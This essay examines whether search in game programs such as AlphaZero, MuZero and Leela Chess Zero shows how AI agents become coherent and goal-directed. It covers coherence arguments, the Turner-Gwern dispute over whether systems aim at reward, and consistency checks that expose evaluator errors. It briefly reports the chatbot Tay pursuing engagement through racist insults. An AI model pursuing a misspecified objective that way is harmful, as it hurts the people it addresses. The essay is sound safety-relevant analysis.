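# Does board-game search show how open-ended AI agents become coherent?

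## The argument from board games and what coherence means

The strongest programs for chess and Go combine a neural network with a search procedure. The network estimates how likely the player to move is to win from a given position. The search procedure plays out many continuations on an internal copy of the board and uses the network's estimates for the positions it reaches to choose a move. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

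The network's ratings are often inconsistent. For example, it may rate a position as nearly won but every position that can follow as roughly even. The program as a whole still plays as if its only goal were to win.

This bears on an old question in AI safety: whether advanced AI systems will be goal-directed, that is, whether they will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. A capable system like that is dangerous if it steers toward the wrong outcomes. Board-game programs look like a working demonstration of how such consistency can arise from inconsistent parts, and people treat them as a model for AI in general. The introduction to the 2026 interview *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* presents AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as the cleanest worked example of search, learning from experience and self-play, and as a guide to how more general AIs might learn.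 The essay *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025) treats the history of computer Go as a roadmap for language-model agents, self-driving cars, theorem provers and robots. The reason it gives is that these problems have fuzzy specifications and huge numbers of possible solutions. Go also has a huge number of possible solutions, but it is precisely specified, and most of the argument that follows depends on that difference.

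### The argument in steps

Neither text is about coherence. The argument that leads from Go programs to coherent agents needs five terms:

- An evaluator is a learned model that scores positions, partial solutions, plans or outputs. Example: a network that looks at a chess position and returns 0.62 as White's chance of winning.
- Search is a procedure that generates and compares many continuations or candidates before the system commits to one. Example: trying out thirty moves, and the likely replies to each, before playing.
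- The composite is the whole system of search plus evaluator, taken as one decision-maker. Example: the program that a human opponent actually faces.
- Coherence is the property of choosing as if by one consistent ranking of outcomes, without cycles or reversals between equivalent descriptions. Example: a diner who takes tea over coffee and coffee over water also takes tea over water, whatever names the menu uses for them.
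- An external test is a test of success whose verdict does not depend on the learned evaluator. Example: counting the score at the end of a game of Go.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The evaluator is inconsistent. Its scores for related positions contradict one another.
2. Search compares many of these scores, and the composite acts on the result of the comparison, not on any single score.
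3. The composite therefore behaves as if it maximized one quantity.
4. So capable agents that people build in this way will be coherent, whatever their parts are like.

The coherence in the last step is imposed coherence, meaning the composite gets it from the search around the evaluator rather than from the evaluator's own judgments. Showing that a network's scores are incoherent therefore doesn't refute the argument, because that is one of its premises.

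*Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a program that stores a table of numbers in which each entry should be the sum of the two before it. If entries four, five and six read 3, 5 and 11, those three entries are enough to show that the table is corrupt, because 3 and 5 make 8. An evaluator's estimates for a few neighbouring positions can be inconsistent in the same way. The value of a position, for the player to move, should equal the value of the best position that player can reach. If a network gives a player a 70% chance of winning in some position, but gives the same player 40%, 50% and 45% after the only three legal moves, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

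A search that looks one move ahead discards the 70% estimate and plays the move that leads to the 50% position. A search that looks further also replaces the 50%, using the estimates for later positions. When a line of play reaches a terminal state, where the game is over, the rules determine the result and the network isn't used.

### Following some ranking is cheap

The third step needs care, because in one sense nearly everything "maximizes one quantity". Suppose a system always picks the option to which a fixed function *f* gives the highest number. If it picks *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, then *f(a)* is at least *f(b)* and *f(b)* is at least *f(c)*, so *f(a)* is at least *f(c)*. With a fixed rule for ties, the system's preferences can therefore never form a cycle, whatever *f* measures. A chess program that scored moves by the alphabetical order of their written names would have consistent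 preferences in this sense, even though it would lose nearly every game.

The function has to meet three mild conditions. It has to stay fixed, score options one at a time, and give each outcome a single score. An evaluator that compares options in pairs can place *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, which leaves no top option to pick. Two different orders of moves in Go often lead to the same position, and a function that scored the order of moves could rank that position above itself. A defender of the ranking can always reply that the two orders count as different outcomes, and a long dispute stems from this reply.

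The usual case for expecting advanced AI to be coherent rests on supposed theorems rather than on search. These theorems would show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. (A strategy is dominated when some available alternative is better by the agent's own standards; expected utility is the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.) Sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies, so the argument concludes that they will be coherent. *There are no coherence theorems*, which sets out this argument, objects that no such theorems exist. The argument from board games can survive that objection because it relies on a mechanism rather than a theorem.

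The argument is harder to defend against an objection from the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah, which Katja Grace (2021) reconstructs in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before replying to it. The objection is that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For any system, one can define a function that returns 1 if the system does what it in fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 if it does anything else. Even a robot that twitches on the floor maximizes this function. Apparent waste doesn't prove that a system is incoherent either. A traveler who pays to fly to Paris and back has spent money to end up at the starting point, but may have wanted a few days in Paris. Saying only that a system maximizes expected utility therefore rules out no behavior and gives no reason to expect the system to have goals in the ordinary sense.

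Economists had met the same difficulty. Zambrano (2005) showed that any sequence of actions is consistent with an agent solving some utility-maximization problem over time, if the analyst sees only the actions and knows nothing about the agent's payoffs or beliefs. How much the hypothesis of utility maximization predicts depends on what the analyst knows about the decision problem, and in Go the analyst knows the payoffs.

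Grace grants that every behavior fits some utility function, but argues that a consideration can make a behavior less likely without making it impossible. Coherence also depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce the behavior, so finding a utility function that fits the behavior does not show that the system is coherent. Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one that adds morning classes for $7 a week, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. The program may simply prefer agreeing to offers. But if it prefers that the user have a good membership and keep their money, it is failing by its own standards, and the program or its makers have a reason to repair it.

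Grace guesses that such repairs usually lead toward ordinary goals. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. The pressure to become coherent can come from the agent's own efforts to change, from a design or selection process aimed at success, or from competition with more coherent rivals. Grace does not know how strong this pressure is, and points out that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it.

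Grace's argument is a good answer to the view that we can learn nothing from coherence, but it gives the argument from board games only limited support. The pressure Grace describes repairs inconsistent preferences, whereas the argument from board games leaves the evaluator inconsistent and relies on search to compensate when the agent makes a choice. Evidence that training removes contradictions would not show that search can compensate for the ones that remain.

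### An objective fixed in advance

Calling a system coherent becomes a substantive claim once we limit what the ranking may be about. *A simple toy coherence theorem* shows this in a small setting. A system moves from state to state, and its current state and action determine the next state. Only the state at a final time *T* has any value. Some policies (complete rules for what to do in each state at each time) are optimal only under the trivial assignment of values, in which all final states are equally good.

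Suppose a policy always stays where it is, in a world where every state is reachable from every other. If it starts in *A*, it stays there although it could reach *B*, so *A* must be at least as good as *B*. It also stays in *B* if it starts there, so *B* must be at least as good as *A*. The same holds for every pair of states, so all states must have equal value.

The general proof works backward from the end. The value of a state at an earlier time is the best final value that the system can still reach from it:

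*V[S, t] = max V[S′, t+1]*, over all states *S′* that are one step from *S*.

An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest such value. If, when both *A* and *B* are within reach at time *t*, it sometimes picks *A* and sometimes picks *B*, then *V[A, t]* and *V[B, t]* must be equal. The final states that the policy reaches from *A* and from *B* must then be equally good. These equalities form chains, because if *X* equals *Y* and *Y* equals *Z*, then *X* equals *Z*. If a chain includes every final state, only the trivial assignment is left. Otherwise, the policy's choices rank the groups of equally good states, and one can use this ranking to assign values for which the policy is optimal.

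None of this holds if rewards are allowed along the way, because one can then reward the policy for whatever it does, as in Shah's construction. The theorem's proof also fails if the system is at all uncertain about which state it is in.

Chess and Go come close to this setting because they involve no chance, both players see everything, and only the end of the game counts. They differ in having an opponent, which the theorem leaves out. But the claim about board-game programs goes further than the theorem. The theorem concerns only whether *some* values over final states fit the behavior, and a program that played brilliantly in order to lose would meet that condition. People are impressed that the composite in AlphaZero pursues one particular assignment, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, which its developers specified before training.

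"Coherent" can mean that a system's choices follow some ranking, or that the system pursues an objective fixed in advance and stated independently of its evaluator. One way to tell which claim is at issue is to ask whether the system's goal could still be stated without the evaluator. In Go it could, because the goal is to finish with the higher score. By contrast, a system might draft fifty essays and submit the one that a learned model scores highest. If the model gives each essay a fixed score, the system's choices follow a ranking and contain no cycles, but the only exact description of what the system maximizes is "the model's score". Essay writing is an open-ended task here, meaning that no external test is available and success is whatever an evaluator or judge decides it is.

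If "coherence" has its weaker meaning, the fourth step of the argument is nearly true by definition and hardly helps us predict what an agent will do. The step would be much more informative with the stronger meaning, but the example supporting it comes from a domain that had an objective from the start.

### Why a goal is easy to state in Go

Other features of Go helped as well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed them in a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo, in Context*:

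1. The game is fully deterministic.
2. Both players see the whole state of the game.
3. The possible moves are discrete.
4. A perfect simulator exists, namely the game itself, so the effect of every move is known exactly.
5. Games are short, at around 200 moves.
6. Evaluation is clear and fast, which permits a great deal of trial and error.
7. Large collections of human games exist from which a program can start learning.

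The last item soon proved unnecessary. Later in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which studied no human games, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The commentary *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) gave a similar list, adding that the rules are fully known and the environment static, and concluded that the number of possible moves is the only hard thing about Go. It described the video game Dota 2 as far beyond AI's reach. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) described StarCraft II as a game that AI still could not beat.

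By the end of 2019 programs had beaten professional players at both games. These games hide information from the players and can run to thousands of actions, so they lack several of the conveniences on Karpathy's list, but they still have a simulator and a win condition. Hidden information also makes poker harder, but it is still just as clear who won. In January 2017 the program Libratus, which could not see its opponents' cards, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after twenty days of play.

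The simulator and the clear evaluation are the items on the list that matter most for coherence. Search uses the simulator to work out what each action leads to, and the evaluation gives search its objective.

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) argue in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* that an agent given a perfect model of its environment beforehand has had a large part of the problem solved for it. They propose games whose rules change without warning, such as chess in which the rook suddenly moves like a bishop. The values a program had learned before the change would be worthless, and it could not search without a model of the new rules. Chelsea Finn, who was then using AI to control robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that the celebrated results all came from worlds that a computer can simulate perfectly. Simulations of a robot arm leave out the details of touch,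 so even screwing on a bottle cap takes practice with real bottles.

Choosing the objective is a separate difficulty that better simulation would not remove. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give human life its proper weight in dangerous situations, and no rulebook combines these into a single number. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine. His example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 with the objective of engaging people. Racist insults were the best way to do that, and Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day. Engagement was the wrong objective even though it is easy to measure and does not depend on a learned evaluator.

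Some researchers hoped to get around this by turning more problems into games. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, expected self-play to become increasingly important and suggested it might help train dialogue systems. The magazine's example was Foldit, an online game in which people fold proteins and score points for stable, feasible structures. A program could play Foldit against its own best score. That would give it a win condition, but the scoring formula is a human-designed approximation of how proteins really fold, so a high score would be evidence of a correct structure only as far as the formula was accurate.

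## AlphaZero: how the rules of the game correct the evaluator

AlphaZero has to choose its moves before the result of the game is known, so it relies on its network's estimates of who will win, which may be wrong. The rules of the game correct these estimates during both training and search. They determine the final results from which the network learns, and they give the search an exact result whenever it reaches a position where the game is over.

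*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced the method with AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended it to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. The two programs share their main formulas.

### The network's two outputs

The network takes a position *s* and returns a policy *p* and a value *v*:

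*(p, v) = f(s)*

The policy is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and the search uses it to decide which moves to examine first. The value, which is the evaluator, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move. AlphaGo Zero's games of Go end in a win or a loss, so a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Chess also has draws, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning. A certain draw and a position that each side wins half the time both have a value of 0.

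Silver and colleagues measured how strong AlphaGo Zero's network is without search. When it always chose the move with the highest policy probability, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. Search therefore adds a lot of strength, but the ratings don't show how much of the gain comes from search reaching the end of the game and how much comes from comparing the network's estimates with one another.

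### How the search works

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions that starts from the current one. For every move *a* from a position *s* in the tree, the program stores the number of visits *N*, the total *W* of the values those visits returned, their average *Q = W/N*, and the probability *P* that the policy gave the move. A visit is one pass through the tree, and it has three stages:

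1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest *Q(s, a) + U(s, a)*, and repeats this until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. Expansion. The program runs the network once on the new position. It stores the policy's probabilities for the moves from there, with all visit counts at zero.
3. Backup. The program adds 1 to the visit count of every move along the path and updates each average with the new value. The sign of the value alternates from level to level, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

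The second term in the selection rule is an exploration bonus:

*U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))*

The sum runs over all moves *b* from the position, and the constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The bonus is large for a move that has a high policy probability and few visits. It shrinks each time the program visits the move and grows slowly while the program visits other moves. A move with a poor average therefore still gets an occasional visit, as long as the policy gives it some probability. As visits accumulate, the choice of move depends less on the policy and more on the averages.

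In training, AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 visits per move and AlphaZero used 800. After the search, a program playing at full strength chooses the move with the most visits. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero instead chose moves at random in proportion to their visits. It also mixed random noise into the policy at the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that the search might try any move.

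Most strong chess programs before AlphaZero used a minimax search, which assumes that each player always picks the best available move. Minimax keeps only the highest or lowest value at each level, so one badly overrated position can determine the value of the whole line. Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaZero instead averages over all the positions below a move, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Averaging can't remove an error that all those positions share. If the network overrates every position with a certain kind of weak king, the average will also be too high.

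AlphaGo Zero also used averaging to handle the symmetries of Go. Rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value, but a network may rate the eight versions differently. The program chose one of the eight at random before each evaluation, so the averages in the tree mixed the network's biases for different orientations. This is a small, clear case of imposed coherence, because the composite of network and search depends less on how the board is described than a single network estimate does. AlphaZero dropped the technique because chess and shogi lack these symmetries.

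### How the network learns

The program plays against itself, using search for both sides, and stores every position together with the result of the search and the eventual result of the game. Training then adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce this loss:

*l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²*

Here *z* is the actual result for the player to move (+1, 0 or −1). The vector *π* gives the search's probability for each move, based on the visit counts. The last term discourages large weights, and its *c* is a different constant from the one in the selection rule.

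The first term is the squared difference between the evaluator's value, *v*, and the game's result, *z*. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2, the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 if the player to move went on to lose and (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if that player won. Over many similar positions, the average of *z* minimizes the average squared error. So if the player to move wins 60% of such games and loses the rest, training pushes *v* toward 0.2.

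The second term trains the policy to match the search's move probabilities. Suppose the search gives two moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that rates them equally has a loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), while a policy that matches the search has a loss of 0.33. The next search then starts from better suggestions and can spend its visits further down the tree. AlphaGo Zero repeated this loop over 4.9 million games in its first run, which took about three days, and over 29 million games in a second run of 40 days.

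Only *z* brings the result of the game directly into the loss. The policy's target comes from the search, and a bad evaluator can mislead the search.

### Two verdicts from the rules

AlphaZero uses the rules throughout its search to find legal moves and simulate play. The rules also provide the external test by determining who has won. Training uses the outcome of the game as *z*, and the search uses the outcome instead of the network's value whenever a visit reaches a terminal state.

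Even in Go, the developers had to make choices to get an exact result. The usual human scoring methods are not well defined if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territories. AlphaGo Zero therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring in its searches and training games, although its tournament games used Chinese rules. In chess and shogi, AlphaZero's training games counted as draws if they went on too long.

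The evaluator also had some influence on *z*. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned training games that it rated as clearly lost, so in these games an estimate decided when play stopped and who lost. To check these estimates against the rules, the developers switched off resignation in 10% of games, played them to the end, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would give up a game the program could have won. This check was possible only because there were real results to compare the estimates with.

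AlphaGo Zero also used game results to choose between networks. A new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far before it could generate training games. AlphaZero left this step out and kept updating a single network.

### A wrong estimate, with and without a terminal state

A position with two moves shows how the search corrects an error. On a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1, the evaluator gives move A a 0.6 chance of winning and move B a 0.5 chance. But move A is a blunder, because the opponent can reply with checkmate.

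The first visit to A returns the network's 0.6. Nine further visits all follow the checkmating reply. The game is over there, so each of them returns 0, and A's average falls to

*(0.6 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 0.06*

B still has an average of 0.5. But the program plays the move with the most visits, so B also has to overtake A in visits, and the selection rule ensures that it does. Suppose that *c* is 1, the policy gives each move a probability of 0.5, and every visit to B returns 0.5. After one visit to each move, A's total score is 0.95 and B's is 0.85, so the program visits A again and finds the checkmate. A's average drops to 0.3. B's total score is now 0.93 and A's is 0.59, so B gets the next four visits. A doesn't get its tenth visit until the 97th visit overall, when B already has 87.

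If the search is very short, the program can still play the losing move. Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.99 and the search stops after seven visits. Six of them go to A, so the program plays it, even though the search has already reached the checkmate five times. The original error also never disappears completely, because AlphaZero averages the 0.6 with later results instead of marking A as refuted. After a hundred visits, the 0.6 still contributes 0.006 to the average.

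Now remove the terminal state. A still loses, but the loss lies too deep for the search to reach, and the evaluator gives the positions along that line a 0.7 chance of winning for the player who chose A. After the same ten visits, A's average is

*(0.6 + 9 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.69*

The program plays A, and the search has made its estimate worse. More visits to the same line bring the average closer to 0.7. The program's choice is consistent, because A came out ahead of B at every depth the search examined. The composite still follows a single ranking, but that ranking is wrong about which move wins.

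Search can also help without reaching the end of the game. If the evaluator detects the danger one move later and rates those positions at 0.1, A's average falls to (0.6 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.15, and the program switches to B. This works whenever the evaluator is more accurate on later positions than on earlier ones. It often is, because it was trained against actual game results and there is less left to predict near the end of a game.

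Training can also correct the error that the search missed. If the program plays A and loses, the positions it rated at 0.7 enter the training data with *z* = −1, and the network learns to rate them lower. But this requires the opponent to find the winning reply, and in self-play the opponent uses the same network and makes the same mistakes. If neither side sees that A loses, the player who chose it may well win, and training on *z* then reinforces the mistake. *z* accurately records who won the game, but that may not be the player who would have won with best play.

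### Does AlphaZero optimize its reward?

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training a system with rewards does not generally produce a system that aims at reward. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that AlphaZero is an obvious counterexample, and that systems that plan and search are the ones that matter.

Turner replied that AlphaZero isn't a counterexample. Its developers trained an evaluator on the results of games and then ran a search over the evaluator's estimates. In Turner's view, this doesn't show that the whole system aims at the reward. It may aim at something that accompanied reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner would accept Gwern's description for a system that did most of its optimization by searching on the reward itself, for example by working backward from every possible end of the game.

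Gwern answers that with enough visits, the search tree becomes the complete game tree, every line ends in a real result, and the evaluator's errors stop affecting the result. On this view, the network is only a cache, which speeds up the search without changing what it calculates. If the network overvalues captured pieces, a longer search finds the positions where capturing loses, and the program stops capturing there. Gwern adds that the estimates come from the reward, so training eventually corrects them too.

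Gwern's argument requires a search that has an exact simulator, takes its results from the rules, and runs long enough. It also requires the philosophical premise that a system's objective is whatever its behavior approaches as its errors are corrected. Turner's argument assumes that the objective depends on what actually drives the system's choices at the amount of search it uses. For most of a game, the network drives those choices. Each visit adds at most one new position to the tree. In the opening, a 1,600-visit search starting from an empty tree would have to use about an eighth of its visits to follow a single line through the 200 or so moves of a game of Go. Nearly all the values it averages therefore come from the network.

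The mathematics supports Gwern's claim about unlimited search. As the number of visits grows, this kind of tree search approaches the best possible play in games like chess and Go. But it can need an enormous number of visits. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed this for UCT, an older selection rule. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the proof and extended the result to the rule used in AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

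Both proofs use an example that Coquelin and Munos devised, a chain of *D* decisions. At each step the player can stop or continue. Stopping at once earns a reward of 1 − 1/*D*, stopping one step later earns 1 − 2/*D*, and so on down to 0, but a player who continues all the way to the end earns 1. The best line therefore looks worse at every step until the last one. To make the program continue at some step, the exploration bonus has to outweigh a disadvantage of at least 1/*D*. If *m* is the number of visits to a position and *M* the number of visits to the position before it, and *c* now includes the policy's equal weight for both actions, this requires roughly

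*c · √M / (m + 1) ≥ 1/D*, and so *M ≥ (m / cD)²*

Ignoring a constant factor, the number of visits each position needs is about the square of the number the next one needs. Repeated squaring along the chain makes the total grow roughly as 2^(2^*D*), though with a somewhat smaller number in place of *D*. Trying every sequence of *D* choices between two actions would take only 2^*D* attempts.

Coquelin and Munos deliberately constructed this worst case. Orseau and Munos adapt it to AlphaZero by assuming a policy that gives stopping and continuing equal probability, whereas a trained policy might favor the right action from the start. Their proof also doesn't cover programs that avoid visiting the same finished game twice. It does show that Gwern's limit can be correct without predicting the result of a search of any practical length.

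Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested how close such systems come to perfect play by training small AlphaZero systems on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which they had perfect solvers. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. Each setup played 60 games against itself, and every game contained at least one mistake. The systems agreed with the solver on 78.5% of moves in Connect Four, 60.9% in Chomp on a 9×10 board and 47.4% on a 10×11 board.

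The Connect Four figure may overstate the errors, because the solver scores faster wins higher and AlphaZero's reward doesn't. Some of the disagreements may be moves that still win, but more slowly. But in a sample game the solver's evaluation changed repeatedly between won, drawn and lost, so the system was also giving away real wins. This complication doesn't arise in Chomp, where the systems played consistently well only late in the game, once most of the board was gone, as one would expect if the rules correct the evaluator mainly near the end.

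Kong and colleagues also trained a version whose policy learned from the solver's moves, with the same search and number of visits. On the 10×11 Chomp board, it agreed with the solver on every move in all 60 games. The failures on that board without solver training therefore came from what the network had learned, and a search of that length couldn't make up for them. These are small systems, and Chomp is known to be hard for this kind of learning, so the percentages provide little evidence about AlphaZero at chess. But they support Turner's claim that the network has a large influence on a finite search.

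Gwern is right that when a visit reaches a finished game, it exposes errors about winning, and correcting them moves the program's choice toward winning. But as Turner rightly says, with finite search much of what the program does still depends on estimates that no finished game has corrected. Both accept that how far the composite's objective can be separated from its evaluator depends on how much the real reward determines its choices, and this is the important point for the argument about coherence.

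### Winning and the margin of victory

How these programs finish won games is evidence of what they maximize. Go is decided by points, but AlphaGo and its successors get the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by thirty. Suppose one move wins by half a point with 99% probability, and another wins by 20 points with 95% probability. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and there are no draws, the expected rewards are 0.98 and 0.90, so the program chooses the narrow win. A program that maximized the expected margin would choose the other move. If every reasonable move is certain to win, they all have the same expected reward, so the program may give away points that a human player would keep.

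Go programs of this kind do play such slack moves in the endgame. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) traces them to the win-or-lose reward, which is the same for every winning final position. Gwern cites the same pattern in the dispute with Turner. Programs that are ahead sacrifice pieces or territory to make the win safer, and programs that are behind take large risks. This is much easier to explain if they pursue a win than if they mainly pursue captured pieces or territory.

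Pasqualini and colleagues also tried the other reward, training Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, to predict the difference in points instead of the winner on a small 9×9 board. After 1.4 million games against itself, it played sensibly but in an unusual style, which was aggressive and seemed unwilling to sacrifice a few stones for a better final result. In balanced positions, it repeatedly lost games by trying to increase its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win. A strong amateur beat it 14 games to 1, although it had held a clear advantage in several of those games.

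The comparison suggests that the reward shapes what the composite pursues, because the program's style changed with the reward while the basic kind of search stayed the same. It isn't a clean experiment, though. The network trained on points stopped improving early and ended up weaker, so some of the losses may be due to ordinary weakness. New networks also still had to win games, not points, to replace the old ones.

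Slack moves also can't settle the dispute between Gwern and Turner. They are good evidence that the composite optimizes for winning and not points, but they don't show whether this objective comes from terminal states in the search or from *z* in training. The margin would not affect a search that reached the end of every line, or one that relied entirely on an evaluator trained to predict the winner.

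### MuZero: search without the rules

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, removes one of these routes. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for problems that have no exact simulator. One network turns the current position into an internal state (a list of numbers). A second predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward, given an internal state and a move. A third computes the policy and the value from an internal state. The search is much like AlphaZero's, but it runs inside this learned model.

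| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What follows from a move in the search | The rules | The learned model |
| Which moves are legal | The rules, at every position | The rules at the current position only |
| Value of a finished game in the search | The real result | The network's estimate |
| Training target for the value in board games | The real result | The real result |

MuZero's search can continue past the end of the game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value. The example without a terminal state therefore describes how MuZero normally searches. If its opponent can checkmate after move A, the search detects this only if the network has learned to evaluate the position as lost. If the network gives the position a value of 0.7, further visits keep returning about 0.7.

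MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also kept up with AlphaZero in Go when both programs could search for up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Excellent play therefore does not require terminal states in the search. Real results correct MuZero's evaluator only during training, but with enough training games the network can learn so much from them that searching over its own predictions works about as well as AlphaZero's search. This counts against a version of the board-game argument in which search alone turns a poor evaluator into a good player.

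MuZero's results on Atari video games were also excellent, but search helped it much less there. Its scores improved slightly with more visits and leveled off at around 100, perhaps because its model of these games was less accurate. The evaluator is also trained on the real points scored over a number of steps plus the search's estimate of what comes afterward, instead of on a final result, so it learns partly from estimates it helped produce.

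In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's learned model by training an additional network to turn its internal states back into pictures of the game, using 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. The pictures became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted, especially in the Atari games. After 20 steps, even the stones on the Go board were blurred. MuZero still played well because planning made up for some of the errors, but very large search trees could make its play worse.

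In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues found a related weakness in two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The errors grew as the actions became less like those MuZero would choose, because its training data came from its own play. MuZero's policy keeps the search close to familiar actions, which avoids the worst errors but also limits how much MuZero can improve by searching. They did not test board games, where the model may be more reliable.

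Gwern's argument about unlimited search applies to MuZero only if MuZero's learned model of the game gets the relevant consequences right. A tree search approaches the best play in the game it searches. AlphaZero searches the real game, but MuZero searches its model, so when the model gets those consequences wrong, more search makes MuZero better at a slightly different game. Only new results from the real game can correct this.

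## Leela Chess Zero and KataGo: how much error search removes

Unlimited search would remove the effect of every error in AlphaZero's network, but researchers can only find out by measurement how many errors remain after a search of practical length. They have studied this in two open-source programs that use AlphaZero's method and play far better than any human. They looked for evaluations that contradict one another in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, and trained opponents of the Go program KataGo to reach positions that it misjudges.

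### Four checks on Leela

Nobody can say what the correct evaluation of a typical chess position is, which makes it hard to find mistakes in a program that plays better than any possible examiner. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, get around this by comparing evaluations of related positions. If the rules imply that two positions are worth the same and the program rates them differently, at least one rating is wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which. They ran four checks on Leela:

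- Forced moves. When a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result, so the evaluations before and after it should agree.
- Board transformations. If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, directions on the board have no meaning. Rotating or reflecting the board should leave the evaluation unchanged.
- Position mirroring. White takes over Black's setup and Black takes over White's. The player to move has the same prospects as before, with the colors exchanged.
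- Recommended moves. An evaluation is supposed to assume best play by both sides, so it should stay about the same after the program's own top choice.

Fluri and colleagues tested the board transformations on 200,000 random positions without pawns, applying all seven to each position and recording the largest difference in evaluation. The other three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. By default, Leela searched 400 nodes (positions that the search evaluates) for each test position. This is roughly 400 visits, half of what AlphaZero used in training but enough for superhuman play. Leela's evaluations use AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.5 is 25 percentage points in the chance of winning.

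| Check | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The small differences are weak evidence of a fault. Leela rates a position by the average value of its best move, and this average includes some visits to poor replies. After the move, Leela rates the position by the best reply alone. The two ratings can therefore differ a little even if the network makes no mistake, which probably explains part of the gap between the recommended-move check and the mirroring check.

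The large differences are real errors, but they are rare. For recommended moves, they occurred in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one of these positions, from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. The move lets White force checkmate, and when Leela evaluated the position after the move, its estimate fell to 0%.

### What more search achieves

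Fluri and colleagues also repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search:

| Search nodes | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

A single-node search is effectively no search, so the first row describes the network almost alone. The table is therefore close to a direct measurement of imposed coherence. Searching 400 nodes with the same network reduced the largest contradictions about a hundredfold, but the smallest less than threefold. This is good evidence for one part of the board-game argument, that a composite can be much more coherent than its evaluator.

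Further search reduces failures more slowly. Increasing search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cuts the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. The relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If that line continued, cutting failures tenfold would take roughly 13 to 80 times as much search.

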